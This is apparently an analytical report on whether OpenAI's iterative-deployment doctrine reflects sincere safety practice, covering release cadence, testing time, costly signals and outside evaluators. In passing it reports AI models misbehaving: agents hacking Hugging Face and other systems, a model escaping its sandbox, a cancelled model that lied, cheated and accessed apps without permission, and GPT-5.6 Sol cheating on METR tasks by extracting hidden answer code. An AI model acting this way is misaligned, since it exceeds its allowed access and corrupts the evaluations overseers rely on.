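On the other hand, the staff admitted things that a marketing department would have cut. They said they had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse, and that their internal studies of the models' social impact had often "raised more questions than answers". Miles Brundage, who later accused OpenAI of rewriting its history, is the first of the eight listed authors, and Jan Leike is another. These two are unlikely to have been writing just to promote a launch schedule.

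### Ilya Sutskever's change of view

Most of this evidence comes from a company that sells what it releases, but Ilya Sutskever had no product to sell when he moved towards the same conclusion. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a forum post, he co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist until 2024, and took part in Altman's brief removal as chief executive. He then founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $3 billion. SSI planned a "straight shot", building a safe superintelligence in private and releasing nothing along the way.

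In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether that was still the plan, and he said "Maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But over the previous year he had come to think it more important that AI be deployed "incrementally and in advance", and he said this might affect SSI's plans.

His reason was that people can't imagine powerful AI from a description. He said even most people who work on AI can't, because it is too different from what they see every day. Reading an essay about what AI will do has much less effect than watching an AI do it. He predicted that once AI starts to feel powerful, AI companies will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will begin to cooperate on it, and governments and the public will want to act.

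That supports OpenAI's aim of giving society time to adapt, but it isn't an argument that release reveals faults which testing misses. Patel was the one who made that argument. He said that aeroplanes crash less per mile than they did decades ago, and that bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the question was what a company should release first. (The comparison with aeroplanes is also less helpful to OpenAI than it sounds, since aviation regulators can ground an aircraft whatever its manufacturer thinks.)

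Events in 2026 fit Sutskever's prediction fairly well. In September, the heads of several rival companies called for slower development within days of each other. But in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman described the Hugging Face breach as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, and the model responsible was still in testing. People can apparently learn to take AI seriously from an accident that a company discloses, as well as from a released product.

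Sutskever is a more independent witness than Altman, though less independent than someone with no AI company to fund. His concession went against his own company's stated plan and favored OpenAI, which he had left on bad terms, and people rarely make such concessions for convenience. But SSI will need income eventually. When Patel asked how it would make money, Sutskever said that the answer would reveal itself, and releasing a product earlier is one obvious answer. He was also not an outsider to the doctrine, since OpenAI had thanked him for feedback on the 2022 post.

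### Money, rivals and concentrated power

Developers say that release not only helps them find faults but also brings in revenue that pays for safety research. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that Microsoft's investment gave OpenAI the capital and computing power to "develop, test, and improve" its technology. He had written earlier that year that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. If he is right, safety researchers need access to frontier models and the money to pay for them.

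But the revenue that funds safety research also pays for more powerful models. If a launch brings in an extra $1 billion, and the company spends $50 million of it on safety research and $600 million on training a successor, the safety team has more money but also a harder problem and perhaps less time to solve it. Altman wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. That is a sensible test, and the funding argument works only for a company that passes it.

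SSI's $3 billion shows that a well-known founder can get investors to fund safety research without selling anything. Sutskever said the gap between SSI and its larger rivals was smaller than it looked, because they devote much of their computing power to serving customers and much of their research effort to product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. A company with no customers probably couldn't raise enough to do safety research at that scale.

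Developers also argue that if a careful company holds back, a less careful rival will take its place, and the public will face the same risks with worse safeguards. Altman has usually made this argument about countries rather than companies. In May 2025, he told a Senate hearing that America needed to stay ahead in AI and that ill-considered regulation should not slow the country down (Fortune, 2025).

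This reasoning can be correct for each company and still disastrous for all of them together. If five companies think this way, all five release, and each can truthfully say that the others would have released anyway. The reasoning also justifies less than companies tend to claim, because a rival's launch next week may be a reason to launch next week too, but not to launch first. It also fails if the careful company's own launches make its rivals hurry, as Mowshowitz thinks happened with ChatGPT.

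Altman has since put a limit on it. In September 2026 he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that called for pacing frontier development, an idea Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also welcomed. Altman added that companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. If rivals can influence each other's pace in this way, nobody can treat their behaviour as fixed.

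The argument about power is the most interesting of these replies because it applies even if a company could keep its models perfectly secure. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or its power will be spread widely among people, and that he wanted as many people as possible to have general AI. A company that kept its best system to itself could use it to beat every competitor or influence politics without the public knowing the system existed. Defenders would also lose out. Altman wants society to use each new generation of models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, so people outside OpenAI need access to them.

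But selling access to a model doesn't give customers control of it. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models, the numbers that make up the trained network, only with Microsoft. Keeping the weights has safety benefits, because OpenAI can watch for misuse and cut people off, but it also lets OpenAI decide who may use the model, for what and at what price. Release also doesn't close the gap between the models the company has and those the public can use. When Fortune interviewed Altman in September 2026, OpenAI's latest public model was GPT-6 Astra, and an unreleased system had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

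Outside inspectors, or a duty to disclose what unreleased models can do, would deal with much of the secrecy without a general release. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes the principles as a defence of OpenAI's business decisions, and Altman uses one of them to explain why the company buys so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small. Still, the danger he describes is real, and critics who want powerful models to stay inside companies need an answer to it.

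### How broad and how fast

The GPT-3 lessons came from a product with a waiting list, private betas and a review of what each customer wanted to build. By August 2026, Altman was describing release on a much larger scale. According to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼：AI仍未到“iPhone时刻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, OpenAI puts each generation of models in front of more than a hundred million users as soon as it can and watches for alignment failures and security flaws. He said you can't solve the problem by cutting off contact with reality.

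If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million conversations, a developer therefore needs about three million conversations. Ten thousand invited users holding ten conversations a day would reach that total in a month, and about three of those conversations would go wrong. At the same rate, a hundred million users would reach it in under five minutes, but they would have about a thousand bad conversations by the end of the first day, because the developer is unlikely to have fixed the fault by then.

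The calculation overstates what small trials can reveal, because it assumes that invited users behave like everyone else. People who sell dubious medical products don't apply to become trusted partners, and a pilot may include nobody who talks to a chatbot all night during a mental health crisis. Other effects appear only at scale, such as how schools change when most pupils have the same assistant. A developer eventually needs a broad release to learn about these effects.

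The argument supports widening access in stages, moving on once each new group has stopped finding serious new problems. This is close to what Altman described to the Senate in 2023. The staggered launch of GPT-5.6 shows that OpenAI can still do this with a major product. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman said the company made "many changes" during its talks with officials before the wide release, but he didn't say what they were.

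Altman also seems to mean more than selling a product when he talks about contact with reality. According to a New York Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he told the DealBook conference on 18 November that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. He described the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which had reached several companies and government systems, as lessons. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face were in testing and had no customers. That episode is good evidence that laboratories miss problems, but it does not show that a company has to sell a model to find them.

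Someone also has to decide that the benefits of release justify the harm. In October Altman said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reported that he meant misuse, scams and hacks, and was arguing against Anthropic's call to slow down. Societies often accept such trade-offs, as they do with cars. But a trade-off that is reasonable for scams may not be reasonable for a pathogen, so accepting one model's risks doesn't settle whether to accept the next model's.

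One argument for releasing models quickly is that delay makes the eventual shock worse. If a company finishes a new model every six months and releases each one immediately, the public has to adjust to only one step at a time. If it holds two back and releases only the third, the public waits eighteen months and then faces three steps at once.

This argument takes the speed of development as given, but OpenAI chooses how fast it develops. Altman accepted in September that pacing means going more slowly than the company could. The argument supports releasing a model soon after finishing it, but it does not justify finishing the next one sooner, which money from a launch may lead OpenAI to do.

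Altman's observations also suggest that society needs longer intervals between releases. He said in August that he had expected GPT-4 to transform the software industry immediately in 2023, and that it hadn't because the economy has enormous inertia. He thought this was good because it makes the transition smoother. But if people and institutions take years to change their habits and a new generation of models is released every few months, several more will arrive before they have adjusted to the first. The developer has a similar problem when diagnosing a fault takes longer than training the next model.

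### If progress is not continuous

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI reasoned that if AI advanced by sudden leaps rather than continuously, people could only practise for the decisive moment, and developers should treat today's systems with far more caution than their power seems to warrant. By that reasoning, a developer that stopped believing progress was continuous would have to be much more careful about releasing models.

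The company said that even in a continuous world, insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future systems and new training methods.

Gradual improvement in a model's abilities can also produce abrupt changes in what it manages to do. If a task has 20 steps and all of them have to succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about 1% of the time. The completion rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. If the task is breaking into a company's network, a developer might see one generation of model fail almost always and the next succeed quite often.

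OpenAI's safeguards fell behind in a similar way when its older controls proved inadequate for the long-running model that posted its results on GitHub.

Lessons about people probably carry over to later releases better than lessons about models do. A spammer who abused GPT-3 will want much the same things from GPT-6, so a developer can keep using what it has learned about spammers. A model that escapes from its sandbox is doing something earlier models couldn't do, so experience with those models may be little help. Iterative deployment is therefore more convincing as a defence against misuse than as a way to keep control of systems more capable than any before them.

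Altman's recent statements are hard to reconcile with a single view of whether AI progress is gradual. He told Axios (2026) in September that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", and that the next generation of models would be sobering for everybody. He also told Fortune that he hadn't expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon. That surprise doesn't prove that progress jumped, since a forecaster can misjudge the date of a milestone even when progress is smooth. But in 2023 he wrote that even if the transition to very powerful AI started slowly, he expected it to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". If he is right, iterative deployment will be least reliable in those final stages, when the stakes are highest.

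In the same Axios interview he said that "it has all gone quite well so far", and in August he argued that people should update their predictions because doomsday hadn't come. Anyone who expected disaster from GPT-2 or GPT-4 should trust their forecasts less. But the argument doesn't work against people who expect disaster only from systems much more capable than humans, because they also expected things to go well until now.

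OpenAI has partly adjusted its practice to this problem. Altman wrote in September that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused more on deploying finished models than on what happens during development. OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman told Fortune that the company should neither train nor deploy a model without a credible safety case. This is a sensible change, and also an admission that some lessons would come too late if a developer waited to learn them from users.

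### Whether motive matters

This assessment has not depended on whether Altman wants money. OpenAI's motives don't affect whether lessons carry over from one model to the next, or the arithmetic about rare failures. Critics who treat OpenAI's finances as a refutation of iterative deployment commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Sutskever's lack of a product doesn't make the argument for iterative deployment valid either.

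But OpenAI asks the public to accept its argument and also to believe reports that people can't check, such as that a model passed its tests, that its safeguards are good enough, or that a worrying result was a quirk of the experiment. A chemist can judge a drug company's explanation of why its pill should lower blood pressure without knowing anything about the company. But if the company keeps its trial data private, the chemist can't check whether the pill worked in the trials, and has to ask how honest the company is and what it stands to gain.

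OpenAI's general case for release can be sound even if a particular launch is reckless. Somebody has to judge whether the testers' findings are serious and whether the next model is still similar enough to the last, and motivated reasoning can tilt that judgement towards launching. OpenAI has set no threshold for changing its approach, so the public is relying on its leaders to recognise when to change it.

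Statements of good intent do little to settle this question. A commenter on the forum post *An alien mind from OAI chief scientist seems newly cautious* wrote that AI companies had been making "nice-sounding noises" for years, and that only "concrete costly actions" would change their opinion. That is a little harsh, since critics can at least hold a company to its public statements. But Altman told the DealBook audience both that OpenAI must balance safety against progress and that it planned to become a public company. Even if we accept everything he said, we still don't know whether he would favor safety or progress in a close case.

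Letting outsiders examine the evidence would help more. That same week, OpenAI announced that it was bringing in independent researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, to assess safety. The public has less need to trust Altman's motives when such evaluators can see more and publish their findings more freely.

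## What evidence could tell a safety strategy from a convenient one

Outside evaluators can help settle the argument about iterative deployment only if they know which observations would count for or against it. OpenAI and its critics agree that real use exposes faults that testing misses, that launches bring in money, and that some people get hurt. They disagree about whether safety evidence can stop a release that would be profitable, and whether lessons from one release come in time to change the next.

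A company could do well on one of these points and badly on the other. Suppose the chief executive who launched her assistant on a Tuesday had engineers ready to search the logs. Her company might learn a lot from its users, even though nothing the testers found could have changed the launch date. Another company might cancel an alarming model, then train its successor the same way and find the same fault a year later.

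If a developer carries lessons from one system to the next, there should be evidence that it found a fault in one system, built a test for it, ran that test on the next system, and let the result affect the launch. OpenAI came close to this when it built new tests after its long-running model escaped from its sandbox. But the model was in internal use, so pausing it probably cost the company few sales. A repair to the current product is weaker evidence that lessons carry over, because the next model may fail in the same way.

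Mowshowitz sets the condition that developers must use iterative deployment partly to learn when to stop. If a developer uses what it learns only to fix problems, and never to cancel or delay a release, it will launch on the same dates whatever happens to its users. Mowshowitz also argues that a developer who waits for visible harm before becoming cautious will act too late, because AI is improving exponentially.

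In this report, a strategy is sincere if safety evidence can stop a profitable release and the developer applies what it learns to the next system. It is convenient if the developer gives safety reasons for a release but launches regardless of the safety evidence. The developer might be using safety as a pretext, engaging in motivated reasoning, or operating without anyone who can veto a release on safety grounds.

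### What statements and routine launches can show

A statement of good intent is informative only if companies that make it behave better than companies that don't, and any developer can say that it takes safety seriously. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that such statements can't work as signals on their own, and asks how easily a company could send a given signal without doing what it implies. She also warns that a reliable signal can become unreliable once people know its purpose. For example, if regulators began to judge companies by the length of their system cards, companies would write longer cards whether or not their systems were safer.

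Dates are harder to fake than statements. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical newsletter article, argues from dates alone because "intentions are the one thing a timeline cannot show you". A timeline can't prove intentions, but some events are much more likely if a company's safety strategy is sincere than if it is merely convenient, or the reverse, and those events should change an outsider's mind. One of the newsletter's examples, a call to slow down that came three days after a call to go public, is weak evidence because a company could have done both in the same week whether its strategy was sincere or convenient.

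### Acts that a careless company would avoid

A costly signal is an action that shows intent because someone without that intent would lose too much by taking it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states signal their intentions, points out that an honest sender may lose nothing by it. For example, a roofer who does good work can promise a full refund if the roof leaks within ten years and expect to keep the money, while a careless roofer who made the same promise would expect to lose it.

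Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in a 2023 report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was then also on OpenAI's board. The report describes four kinds of costly signal, taken from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek distinguished them by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the sender's later conduct affects the cost.

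| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Tools that keep account of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

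Lost revenue can be an installment cost too, which is how Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Anthropic's delay of its chatbot Claude in 2022.

Quek ran experiments on how believable each kind of signal is. Small sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made signals no more credible than free statements, while large ones made them much more credible. Reducible costs helped even when they were small. The experiments were about states and measured only what people believed, but they suggest that outsiders should ask how large a cost is for the company paying it. A sender can also promise installment costs and then not pay them, as OpenAI reportedly did with computing power for its Superalignment team.

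Signals can mislead even when sending them requires a sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Much of the argument also applies to companies, though they differ from states.

Sunk costs, such as money spent on a testing laboratory, are a poor signal of sincerity when an insincere company gains as much from being trusted as a sincere one. A company that intends to launch regardless of what its testers find still benefits from looking careful, because this attracts staff and customers and may keep regulators away. A $100 million laboratory would take less than 0.1% of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026, and having it wouldn't make a reckless launch any less profitable.

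A public promise affects the later choice, but it binds a company only if the company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from the launch. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the country seemed to gain. Customers might likewise forgive a company that broke a safety promise and gave them a better assistant.

A signal can also become less informative as the stakes grow. A developer that gave up $50 million by waiting a month in 2022 hasn't shown that it would give up $5 billion in 2027. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They call a change in the sender's aims a "type shift", which can happen when new people take over or the same people change their minds. Leike and Brundage, for example, have both left OpenAI since helping to write its 2022 commitment to safety research.

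Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that a government places in escrow and forfeits if it breaks its word. A developer could similarly deposit $5 billion and lose it if it launched a model that had failed agreed tests. Their strongest option is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the feared action impossible or nearly so. A company's closest equivalent might be giving an outside body the power to block launches. These devices may suit companies better than superpowers, because courts can enforce a company's contracts.

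A company that sends no such signals may still be sincere. Yoder notes that gestures of reassurance often hurt honest senders too, as when a peaceful state cuts its army and becomes vulnerable to its neighbours. For much the same reason, a developer that believes it must stay at the frontier to do useful safety work would be reluctant to accept a long delay.

### How far each observation should move an outsider

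A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. It tells an outsider how far to change their mind:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An outsider might start by assigning a 50% probability that safety evidence can block a release at a particular company. The probabilities in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

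Almost any large developer will publish a system card with a major model. If the chance of publishing one is 0.95 with a veto and 0.90 without, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the outsider's probability that a veto exists rises from 50% to 51%. A missing card would be more informative, because its chance is 0.05 with a veto and 0.10 without. That would halve the odds and lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

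Suppose a flagship model does badly in safety tests and the company cancels it. With a veto, the chance of cancellation might be 0.6, since the company could have delayed and repaired the model instead. Without a veto, it might be 0.2, since companies also drop models for other reasons. Cancellation is then three times as likely with a veto, so the outsider's estimate that the veto exists rises from 50% to 75%.

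Some months later the company launches another model over its testers' warnings. If a company with a veto is half as likely to do that as one without, the odds of a veto fall from 3 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Someone who was more suspicious and gave the veto a 20% chance at the start would end at 27%. The two observers still disagree, but the evidence as a whole has made both slightly more trusting than they were at the start.

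A company that has published nineteen system cards will probably publish another out of habit, regardless of how much power its testers have. The outsider would therefore be wrong to multiply the ratios for all twenty cards, because multiplying assumes that each card is independent evidence. The result would be about 75%, the same as for one cancelled flagship.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner took a similar view of GPT-4's system card. Researchers thought well of it, but it did less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The release of ChatGPT four months earlier, and the rush it caused among competitors, overshadowed the card.

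Outsiders also see a selective record of a company's decisions. A company has good reason to announce a cancellation that makes it look careful and to keep quiet about a warning it overruled. Suppose that a company with a veto has a 20% chance of overruling a serious warning in a given year, and a company without one has a 40% chance. An outsider who thinks a company is 50% likely to have a veto should raise that estimate to 57% after a year with no report of an overruled warning, if the public always learns of such cases. If the public learns of only one case in ten, the estimate should rise to less than 51%. Leaks can distort the record in the other direction, since former staff and journalists have less reason to publicise a warning that the company heeded.

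*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to companies' non-public information, so that the public needn't rely on developers "grading their own homework". Companies and governments don't always welcome such scrutiny. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, and that the US government was refusing to publish its own AI security framework.

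### Other reasons for a careful act

A company may cancel or delay a model for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as lacking the computing power to serve everyone who wants it. If a shortage alone would have led the company in the example to cancel its flagship half the time, the chance of a cancellation might be 0.5 without a veto and 0.75 with one. The ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and the outsider who started at 50% should end up at 60% instead of 75%.

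A release limited under government pressure can look like a company's own caution. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models came under government pressure over security concerns before their limited first release. Someone who saw only the short list of partners might have credited OpenAI with the decision to limit access.

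Legal risk and bad publicity are harder to separate from safety as motives, because lawsuits and newspaper stories are often about real harm. Comparing dates can help. If a company had clear evidence of harm in January but didn't withdraw the feature until June, two days after a family sued, the lawsuit explains the timing better than the evidence does.

A mistake can make a company look more reckless than it is. Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and Anthropic believes this would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is evidence of poor safety engineering, but it doesn't show that anyone ignored a warning for the sake of profit.

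Calling a model dangerous can also be good publicity. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration, and according to Fortune (2025) some critics asked whether this was a publicity stunt. A desire for publicity explains a short delay better than a cancellation, because a company that has advertised a model this way will usually want to sell it.

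Each of these reasons implies different behaviour later. Yoder describes the same difficulty with China's claims in the South China Sea. The claims might be about natural resources, military power, control of trade or national identity, so other countries can't tell from them alone how China will behave elsewhere. Similarly, a delay caused by a shortage of chips doesn't show what the company will do when it has enough, but a company that delayed a model because of a test result might do so again.

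### Predictions made in advance

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks Anthropic's employees to "pre-register what kind of evidence would cause you to leave". Choosing the evidence in advance is also useful for judging companies, since someone who picks the standard afterwards can make almost any record look careful or greedy. The safety and commercial hypotheses predict different behaviour in at least five areas.

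| Test | A sincere strategy predicts | A convenient strategy predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace | Testing takes longer when a model is much more capable or behaves in new ways, and the launch date moves to allow for it | Launch dates follow rivals and funding rounds, and testing has to fit the time left |
| Warnings | Serious warnings sometimes delay or change a launch | Launches go ahead, and the company deals with warnings afterwards if at all |
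| Withdrawals | The company removes a harmful feature on its own evidence, even if the feature is popular | The company waits for lawsuits, bad press or regulators |
| Cancellations | The company sometimes gives up a model that would have sold well | The company drops only models that are weak, too expensive to run or forbidden |
| Commitments | Promises survive when they start to cost money | Promises weaken shortly before they would block a launch |

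Whether testers get enough time for how much the model has changed, and whether staff can diagnose one model's faults before the company releases the next, are more useful evidence than the number of releases. A large number doesn't favour either hypothesis by itself, because a company sincere about safety might release small changes every month.

Testers raise concerns about most models, and a company that stopped for every concern would release very little. Even a sincere developer will overrule some warnings. It should write down its reasons before the launch, while the outcome is still unknown. It should also check reassuring results as carefully as alarming ones.

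A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it and roll back to an earlier version, but it can't recall weights it has published. Mowshowitz thinks developers who keep control of their models can responsibly move much faster, because they have better options if something goes wrong. A sincere developer should therefore want stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening a service it can switch off. After withdrawing a model, it should also test later models for the same fault.

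Cancellations are rare, and their value as evidence depends on what the company gives up. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the model over safety concerns. To judge what OpenAI gave up, an outsider would want to know how soon a comparable model followed and how many customers went to a rival in the meantime.

A commitment is useful as evidence only if it is precise enough for a company to break. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turns companies' pledges into criteria that an outsider can check. For example, companies had promised to include AI in their bug bounty programmes, which reward people who report flaws, so the criterion is whether a company has expanded its existing programme to cover AI systems. An outsider could not do the same check on Altman's promise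 to change OpenAI's plans, because the promise has no threshold.

A sincere developer may still drop a promise that proves useless, as OpenAI's limits on the length of GPT-3's output did, but it should be able to point to the evidence that changed its mind. Some of its revisions should also make its rules stricter, since what it learns is unlikely to justify faster launches every time.

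## The pace of releases and the time left for testing

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI took 14 months to release its next major model. Since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the company has released one about every two months. A faster schedule can leave testers less time before a launch, and it leaves the company less time afterwards to learn lessons for the next model.

| Model | Released | Days since previous | Testing time, where known |
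| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | Over six months; training ended about August 2022 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 | Reportedly about a week |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 168 | – |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 | Reportedly under a week for some testers |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | Four weeks for one outside evaluator |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | – |
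| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 | Included a 13-day limited preview |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | OpenAI added tests and slowed the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | OpenAI was still changing the model in the last days |

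The list leaves out smaller models and variants, such as GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, so customers got new models more often than it shows.

The intervals between major releases averaged 175 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 58 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was fastest between November 2025 and April 2026, when it released five major models about 40 days apart. The average interval has since risen to about 69 days, though not entirely by plan. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners for 13 days at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It also planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Gangwar reported, but cancelled the model. That launch would have come four to eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra, but the next flagship came after nearly eleven weeks.

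A company can launch models often and still test each one for a long time, because it can work on several at once. Suppose three teams each spend six months testing a model, and they start two months apart. The company then launches a model every two months, and each one still gets six months of tests. But when the first model reaches the public, the next two are already trained, so anything the company learns from the first model's users comes too late to affect how those two are trained. If the company wants to test each model for that long and also use what it learns from one release in training the next, it has to launch less often.

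### The same pace at Anthropic

Anthropic has never emphasized iterative deployment as much as OpenAI has, but it released major models just as often in the year to February 2026.

| Developer | Major releases, 24 February 2025 to 5 February 2026 | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex | 69 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February) | 69 days |
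| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | 238 days |

Google looks slower partly because it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro several times without changing the version number. OpenAI and Anthropic release models at a similar pace, so OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment is unlikely to be what determines its pace. Competition and the speed of research are more likely explanations, since they affect both companies.

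Anthropic seems to have kept up this pace or gone faster during 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, it compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When it launched GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, it compared that model with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. By 22 September, Anthropic had published a system card for Opus 5.5. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says OpenAI had by then fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

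### From six months to days

Critics compare the testing of later models with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving. A person familiar with the GPT-4 tests told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Testers who had only a week might have missed them.

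The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers had about a week to test GPT-4o. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests, and one insider said, "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company had cut no corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that such short testing had become common. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

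These sources were anonymous, and people with complaints are more likely to leak. But OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. It said that automating some of the tests had let it reduce the time, and that it had tested its models and mitigated the catastrophic risks. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told the newsletter that information about safety procedures was so divided up inside OpenAI that they "could never really tell what we had promised".

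The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair, because OpenAI spent part of those six months improving GPT-4 and had to work out how to test a model of that kind. By 2025 it could reuse much of that work, which would easily explain a drop from six months to two. It is harder to explain a drop to a few days this way, especially for o3, which reasoned at length before answering and so behaved differently from GPT-4.

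Testers also need to examine the model that customers will get. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on checkpoints, versions saved before training was complete, and then kept improving the model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were practically identical to what it released.

That answer would be harder to give for GPT-6.2. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early reviewers complained that the model got stuck in loops and abandoned tasks, and that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI responded that some of them had missed substantial changes from the final three to four days before launch. If the changes were large enough to make reviews out of date, they might have made some safety results out of date too, although they may have concerned ease of use more than anything dangerous. OpenAI could have repeated its automated tests in that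 time, but an outside group that needs two weeks could not have repeated its work.

### How long outside evaluators get

METR, one of the few outside groups that regularly tests frontier models before release, had access to GPT-5 for the four weeks before its launch in August 2025. It examined whether the model, or a somewhat improved version, could pose certain catastrophic risks, but did not assess misuse or alignment.

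METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, about half the time OpenAI had given it for GPT-5 a year earlier. The two evaluations had different aims, though, and two cases from different companies are too few to show a trend. METR gave Opus 5.5 five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, to judge how much the model would speed up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

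OpenAI gave METR broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). It also shared incidents from its own internal use. But METR still couldn't reliably estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

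METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR discarded those attempts. METR concluded that none of these numbers was robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on results that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI.

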